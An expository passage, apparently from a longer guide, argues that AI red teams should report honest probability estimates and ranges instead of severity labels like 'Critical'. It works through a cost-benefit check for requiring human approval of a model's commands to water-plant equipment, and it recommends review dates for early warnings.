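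Testers can put their caution in a separate recommendation and leave the probability as an honest estimate. In the water-plant example, the red team might recommend that a person approve any command the model sends to industrial equipment. Suppose this would cost $20,000 and prevent half of the attacks, because the other attackers would switch to the older model. It is worth doing if

probability × $5 million × 0.5 > $20,000

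which is true for any probability above 0.8%. The red team's estimate of 2% therefore justifies the measure, and the report can say: "We think an attack is very unlikely, and we recommend this safeguard anyway." A reader who believes the bottom of the range, 0.5%, can see exactly why they disagree. If the red team had written "Critical" to get the safeguard adopted, that reader would have nothing to argue with except the red team's honesty.

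A figure like 2% is a guess, but so is a label like "Critical", and nobody can examine the guess behind the label. Giving a range helps, and so does publishing the estimates of several raters who haven't discussed them. If those estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, readers should see that spread, which a single average would hide.

People tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards testers for raising the alarm. Employers can reduce this incentive by judging testers on all their forecasts, including those that no disaster followed, and by keeping the original entries so that investigators can see what the tester knew at the time.

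An early warning should also include a date when the tester will review it. By then, someone may have reproduced the result, tried it with safeguards on, or found that an older model does the same, and the tester can raise or lower the probability, or withdraw the warning. If nobody has done any of that work, the tester should note this in the entry, because the warning is no more reliable than when it was issued.
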